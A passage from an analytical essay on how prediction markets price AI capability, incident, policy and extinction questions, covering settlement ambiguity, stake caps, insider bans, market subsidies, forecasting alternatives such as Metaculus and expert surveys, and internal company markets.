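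Uncertain rulings distort the prices of rare events even more. Polymarket can split the payout between the two sides, and a Kalshi rule filing provides for a "fair payout allocation" when missing data leave the outcome unclear. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system causes a fatal accident. There is a 2% chance that one clearly does, and a 6% chance of an accident whose cause stays in dispute, in which case each side receives 50 cents. The contract is worth 2 + 3 = 5 cents, and 3 of those cents come from the possible dispute.

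*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that pays participants without a ruling on the outcome. Participants give forecasts one after another, and after each forecast the market may end at random. Nearly everyone is paid according to how close they came to the final forecast, because the last person has seen all the earlier forecasts and so has the most information. Such a market could pay out on a question about human extinction without waiting for the outcome. But if all the participants shared the same mistaken view of AI risk, they would be paid for agreeing with one another, and the actual outcome would not affect their payments.

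### Which obstacle matters first?

Lifting a restriction makes a price more informative only if nothing else is keeping it uninformative. The ranking in the table is the author's judgement, based on the evidence above and in earlier sections, and no study has tested it.

| Question | Main obstacle | Next obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: a model reaches a stated score on a hacking test within a year | Weak demand | Insider ban |
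| Capability: AGI by 2030 | Wording | Waiting costs, where the venue pays no interest |
| Incident: an AI accident kills 100 people within a year | Weak demand | Wording, then the bias in cheap contracts |
| Incident: an AI-enabled attack shuts down a power grid | Legal ban on US exchanges | Weak demand |
| Policy: Congress passes an AI law this year | Weak demand | Wording |
| Human extinction | No way to pay the winner | None that matters |

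The hacking test has no legal or settlement problem, so the first obstacle to informative prices is weak demand. A ban on insider trading would matter once the market attracted more money. Such a ban is already the main obstacle for the monthly leaderboard contracts, which have plenty of traders but have had poor early prices.

The restrictions do the least harm to markets on policy questions, because much of the evidence about a bill is public. The harder problem in these markets is deciding which laws count, as with the very broad contract on data centre bans.

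The table omits stake caps and account restrictions because the main AI venues don't limit winners and few AI contracts attract enough money for a cap to matter. Caps could matter if these contracts grew to the size of election markets.

The accident contract is the least certain case. It appears to be absent from Polymarket's offshore exchange, which suggests weak demand. But hospitals, airlines and insurers might want to protect themselves against AI accidents, and few of them would do so on an offshore cryptocurrency exchange. If they would trade on a US exchange, uncertainty about what the CFTC allows could be a bigger obstacle than lack of interest.

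## How should AI market prices be used, and what could improve them?

Readers often see an AI market price without learning how many people traded or what would make the contract pay out. Nechepurenko argues that journalists and donors tend to rely on prediction markets while trading is still thin, when one large order moves the price most.

Some prices have no trades behind them. In July 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model* showed Polymarket's prices for which company would have the best model at the end of December. Google was at 12 cents, OpenAI at 9, and "Company B", a placeholder whose contract nobody had traded, at 50.

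### Six checks on a price

A reader can judge most prices by asking who may trade, how much they may stake, how much money would move the price five points, how long the contract has left, exactly what settles it, and whether another venue's price is similar.

The cost of moving an exchange price by five points is the total cost of buying every contract on offer within five cents of the current price. For one weekly contract on the best AI model, Polymarket Explorer's *Will claude-opus-4-7-thinking have the best AI model on May 8 2026?* shows $11,371 in standing offers at all prices, so a five-point move would have cost less than that. A company or campaigner might move the price to get a headline. If they would gain more from the move than it costs, the price deserves little trust until other traders have had time to respond.

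The table applies the six checks to two contracts.

| Check | Polymarket: Google has the best model at the end of November (97.25% on 24 November 2026) | Manifold: AI blamed for at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 (73% in February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may trade? | The public outside blocked countries, but not staff of the companies involved | Anyone with a free account |
| What cap applies? | None reported | The trader's balance of play money |
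| What would move it five points? | A modest sum, because the price is near 100% | Roughly 300 units of play money up, 100 down |
| How long until settlement? | Six days | Almost ten years |
| What settles it? | Arena's text leaderboard | An official report or a major news article |
| Does another venue agree? | No exact match | No exact match |

### A leaderboard contract with six days to run

On 24 November, the public leaderboard showed Google's models in the top three places. Six days of interest at 4% a year is less than a tenth of a cent per dollar, so the wait hardly affected the price. The main risk to Google's lead was a strong release by a rival, and Polymarket bars the people who would have known about one from trading. The price therefore shows that outsiders saw little sign of such a release.

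Pushing down a price this high is cheap. If traders were offering 100,000 "no" contracts at an average of 5 cents, someone could buy them all for $5,000. Near 50 cents, the same number of contracts would cost about $50,000. But anyone who disagreed could then buy "yes" at 92 cents and collect $1 within a week, so a false price would probably not last long.

Kalshi sets a loose cap on positions in its contracts on the top model. The contract terms, *TOPMODEL*, set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per model for each trader. In US futures markets, a trader who passes such a level must explain the position if the exchange asks, and may have to stop adding to it. Kalshi adopted these levels in place of fixed limits in a November 2024 filing, which counts the $25,000 as 25,000 contracts. A trader reaches that level by spending $24,250 at 97 cents, but only $500 at 2 cents, so it restricts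 spending on an unlikely winner far more than spending on the favourite. The whole October market on Kalshi drew $96,867 of trading, according to DeFi Rate, so few traders can have come near the level.

Kalshi's prices offer a partial check on Polymarket's. Kalshi lists models rather than companies, so the sum of its prices for Google's models gives a minimum for Google's chance of winning, apart from small differences in the rules. If that sum were well above Polymarket's price for Google, at least one venue would be wrong.

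Settlement rules can differ even within one venue. If Arena closed for good, Polymarket's December contract would settle as "Other", and bets on every named company would lose. The year-end contract would instead settle using another source, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*

### A disaster contract with almost ten years to run

Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* had six traders and a trading volume of 904 mana, the site's play money. Manifold's pricing program uses a different formula, but Hanson's scoring rule gives a rough idea of how easily the price moves. Under that rule, if the program could lose at most 1,000 mana, raising the price from 73% to 78% would cost about 300 mana, and lowering it to 68% would cost about 100. A new user, who gets 1,000 mana from Manifold, could lower the price to about 37% by spending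 it all on "no".

The time to settlement also makes the price less informative. At a 4% interest rate, forgone interest alone could leave the price of a ten-year contract anywhere in a range about 32 cents wide. Play money earns no interest elsewhere, but traders can't use mana tied up in this contract to bet on questions that settle next month.

The contract pays if an official report or a major news organisation names a deployed AI system as a primary cause of 1,000 deaths, in one incident or a clearly linked chain. Its creator later ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would count as they accumulated, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. One trader bought "yes" and linked to an article about AI weapons in Ukraine. The 73% therefore combines the risks of road deaths, war and accidents, and the contract can pay even if no AI system escapes human control.

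The closest comparisons are also on Manifold. In October 2025, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* gave a 71% chance of an AI incident with $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2030. If the chance is the same each year from 2026, that is about 21% a year, compared with about 12% for the 1,000-death contract. These prices imply that a disaster ten times as deadly is more than half as likely, although very large disasters are usually much rarer than medium ones. The ruling on self-driving cars may explain some of this. In May 2026, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance that an uncontrolled AI system would cause over $100 million of damage that year, but it had only 26 traders. The same few people may have set all three prices, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence.

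The 73% price should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. The trader's comment about AI weapons is probably more useful, because it describes a possible cause of the deaths that readers can investigate.

### When a rough price is good enough

A decision often requires a less precise probability than a market price appears to give. A precaution that costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss is worth taking if the chance of the loss is above 2%. Suppose a contract on that loss trades at 10 cents, and the checks suggest a true chance between 5% and 12%. The precaution is worth taking anywhere in that range. If the contract trades at 3 cents and the range is 1% to 4%, the range includes the 2% threshold, so the reader needs other evidence to decide. Scientific American quotes the researcher Richard Borghesi as saying that these markets are most valuable when people treat them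 as "one signal among many".

### Forecasts that need no stakes

Metaculus is a website where people submit probabilities and earn scores instead of money. An Asterisk article by a former Metaculus chief technology officer says the site has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on global risks, health and technology over more than ten years. The article gives no separate score for AI questions, and it does not compare Metaculus with Kalshi and Polymarket because too few questions overlapped.

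Forecasters on Metaculus tie up no money, so they can answer a question about 2040 as easily as one about next week. The site can also ask about human extinction, which no contract can pay out on, and about conditional outcomes, such as the chance of a serious AI incident if Congress passes a licensing law and the chance if it doesn't. The gap between those two answers would show how much difference forecasters expect the law to make, if they allow for a law being more likely when AI already looks dangerous. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a LessWrong post, compares forecasts from Manifold and Metaculus for disasters of different sizes. But someone who spends a month on research for Metaculus is rewarded only with a better score, and institutions have made little use of its forecasts, according to Asterisk.

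Surveys and expert panels can collect opinions from the people who build AI systems without letting them profit from company secrets. It is unclear how well these methods predict AI timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date AI researchers gave for AGI moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047 in one from 2023. The researchers may have been responding to rapid progress, but forecasters have long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, and 2047 was 24 years after the later survey.

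The wording of a survey question, and who chooses to answer it, can also change the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same experts repeatedly, which shows who changes their mind sensibly when evidence arrives. The Delphi method gives experts anonymous feedback on one another's answers over several rounds. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that subject experts often forecast poorly in their own field and that the average of many forecasts is often more accurate.

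AI systems can forecast thousands of questions cheaply, including ones that no exchange would list. A user could also ask the same question in ten wordings to see how much the wording affects the forecast. In January 2024 FutureSearch entered forecasters built on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 in a play-money market, where they outperformed most human traders, according to an Asterisk article whose author runs FutureSearch. Nechepurenko cites a 2024 study in which groups of language models came close to the accuracy of human crowds on prediction-market questions. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute said AI systems might overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026. None of these results is specific to questions about AI.

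Testing AI forecasters on past questions is difficult because they may already know the answers, a problem *AIA Forecaster* calls foreknowledge bias, and because researchers cannot go back and collect human forecasts for comparison. The fairest test uses questions that are still open. AI forecasters are also unlikely to know an unannounced release date or a secret test result, so they lack much the same information as a market without insiders.

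A reader who has two forecasts and doesn't know which is better should usually average them. For forecasts a and b and an outcome o, which is 1 or 0,

((a + b)/2 − o)² = ½[(a − o)² + (b − o)²] − ((a − b)/2)²

The left side is the squared error of the average, and it is always lower than the mean of the two forecasts' squared errors. In August 2026, traders gave Anthropic a 60% chance of leading Kalshi's coding contract, while the eight-member panel described by 商傳媒 gave it 35%. The average is 47.5%, and its squared error will be about 0.016 lower than the mean of the two forecasts' squared errors, whoever wins. Averaging won't beat the better forecast here, but it protects the reader from relying on the worse one.

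### Paying people to trade

A sponsor who wants a price on a neglected AI question can pay for one. Under Hanson's scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from p to q and holds the position to settlement earns

b × ln(q / p) if the event happens, and b × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it doesn't

Each trader is therefore paid for improving on the previous price and charged for making it worse. Suppose b is $10,000 and the market opens at 50 cents. One trader raises the price to 70 cents, then another lowers it to 60. If the event happens, the first gains $3,365 and the second loses $1,542, and the sponsor pays the difference of $1,823. The sponsor's loss depends only on the opening and final prices, however many people trade, so it cannot exceed b ln 2, here $6,931.

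This money buys the sponsor a market that is always open, on a question the sponsor chose, with a known reward for research. A trader who knows that the chance is 90% can spend $16,094 to raise the price from 50 to 90 cents and expect a profit of $3,681. In Kyle's model, casual traders pay for research, but here the sponsor does.

A stake cap would undo much of this. With an $850 cap, the same trader could raise the price only to about 54 cents and would expect to make $620. Moving it to 90 cents would take 19 capped traders, each of whom would have to know the answer or copy someone who did. The cap would make no difference in a market with b at $500, where the full move costs $805. A cap therefore stops sponsors from buying better research by offering a larger subsidy.

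Markets on rare events are expensive to subsidise. If a contract on a serious AI accident opens at 5 cents and the true chance is 10%, a trader who corrects the price expects to make only $207 with b at $10,000. The sponsor could also lose up to b ln 20, or about $30,000, if the accident happens. This is more than the b ln 2 limit, which applies only to a market that opens at 50 cents.

Much of the subsidy can also go to people who do no research. If trading on the accident contract continues until everyone knows the outcome, the sponsor expects to lose about $3,457. Of that, $207 pays for the correction from 5 to 10 cents, and the other $3,250 goes to whoever trades first on later news, such as the first report of an accident. A sponsor could avoid most of this cost by allowing trading only in January on whether an accident will happen by December, but the price would not reflect anything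 learned after January.

Exchanges already encourage some trading this way. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program*, which began in March 2024, required participating firms to keep quoting prices in designated contracts during set hours. But an exchange has more reason to designate contracts that attract paying customers than ones that inform the public. Users may soon have more say over which markets exchanges list. *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* (Gouker, 2026) describes Kalshi documentation for a system that would let users request new markets on concerts and weather and ask market makers for prices. If Kalshi extended the system to AI accidents, market makers would probably quote high prices to protect themselves against insiders, unless a sponsor covered their losses.

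### Remedies for each restriction

In 2008, 22 economists, including Kenneth Arrow, Thomas Schelling and Robert Shiller, wrote in the journal Science that prediction markets should be free of "unnecessary government restrictions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026). Their evidence was that market prices could improve forecasts of elections, printer sales and the weather. Forecasters soon learn whether they were right about these subjects, which is rarely true of AI disasters.

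The remedy for account restrictions is a minimum-bet rule like the one in New South Wales, which makes bookmakers accept racing bets up to a set amount. Bookmakers depend on racing, but if they had to take AI bets from skilled customers, they could stop offering those bets and lose little business. The rule would also have no effect on exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where most AI trading takes place.

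Where a stake cap is tight, the exchange could let approved researchers exceed it. In the earlier example of a 40-cent contract with a true chance of 50%, an $850 stake would earn too little to pay for serious research, but a $25,000 stake would earn up to $6,250 on average, which could cover a $5,000 study. The strongest objection is that an exchange cannot easily tell a researcher from a manipulator, who could commission a worthless study to qualify. The exchange could require applicants to file their research before trading and publish it after settlement, which would make a bad study embarrassing. Talented amateurs might find this requirement harder to meet than consultancies would. The exemption would also change little for AI contracts while trading in them stays so thin.

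Exchanges can make banned or vague questions tradable by settling them on official findings. A contract on a court judgment can pass the CFTC's tests when a contract on the attack behind it cannot. Kalshi already has a contract that settles on the Library of Congress's record of which bills have become law. *AIPAUSE*, Kalshi's terms for its research-pause contract, relies instead on statements by the AI companies and reporting by The New York Times. The contract pays if one of the four companies it covers pauses work on any model for safety reasons. A company that halts one small experiment and mentions safety could trigger it, while one that shelves its best model without explanation might not.

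Vague wording can lead exchanges to settle the same question differently. Kalshi and Polymarket did this with a question about a Super Bowl, and according to Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*, Kalshi paid 74 cents to holders of "no" and 26 cents to holders of "yes", the last traded prices. Kalshi's *Contract Draft Bug Bounty Program* now pays people who find contradictions or vague terms in the exchange's draft contracts.

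The main objection to settling contracts on official findings is that the findings come late or never. If an AI accident has a 5% chance of happening this year, and investigators have a 40% chance of blaming the AI system before the contract ends, a contract that pays $1 is worth about 2 cents. Extending the deadline by two years would give investigators time to finish, but it would also make the contract more costly for traders to hold. For some harms, no official body has the job of investigating.

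### Markets inside companies

Insider bans keep AI companies' staff out of public markets, but a company could run its own internal market, as Hanson suggests. It would give employees play money or a small budget, subsidise each question with Hanson's rule and pay prizes for good forecasts. The subsidy for fifty questions with b at $1,000, all opening at 50 cents, would be at most $34,657. One question might be whether a model will pass a dangerous-capability test before release.

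One difficulty with internal markets is keeping staff interested. Google's 2005 market included many entertaining questions to encourage people to use it, and an Asterisk author did the same when setting up Google's current market in 2020.

The strongest objection is that companies have good reasons not to want the answers. If an internal price put the chance of a serious incident at 40% and the incident then happened, the price could become evidence in a lawsuit. Managers could avoid this by never asking the question. A regulator could require certain questions, but employees might then bet more cautiously because the answers could hurt their employer.

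Publishing the prices would also reveal secrets. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, was preparing a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *A Manifold Market "Leaked" the AI Extinction Statement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how AI researchers revealed information about it on Manifold more than a week early. CAIS worried that the leak would weaken the statement's impact and asked for the market to be deleted. A company that had to publish its staff's forecasts would face the same problem with every planned release.

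Showing the prices only to a regulator or an outside safety board would protect most secrets, but the public would lose the forecast. Anonymity is harder to protect. If only six engineers understand a particular test, their managers can roughly infer who is worried from a sudden purchase on that question, even if the system hides every name. An outside organisation could run the market and delay its reports by a few weeks, which would make individual bets harder to trace but would also delay warnings.
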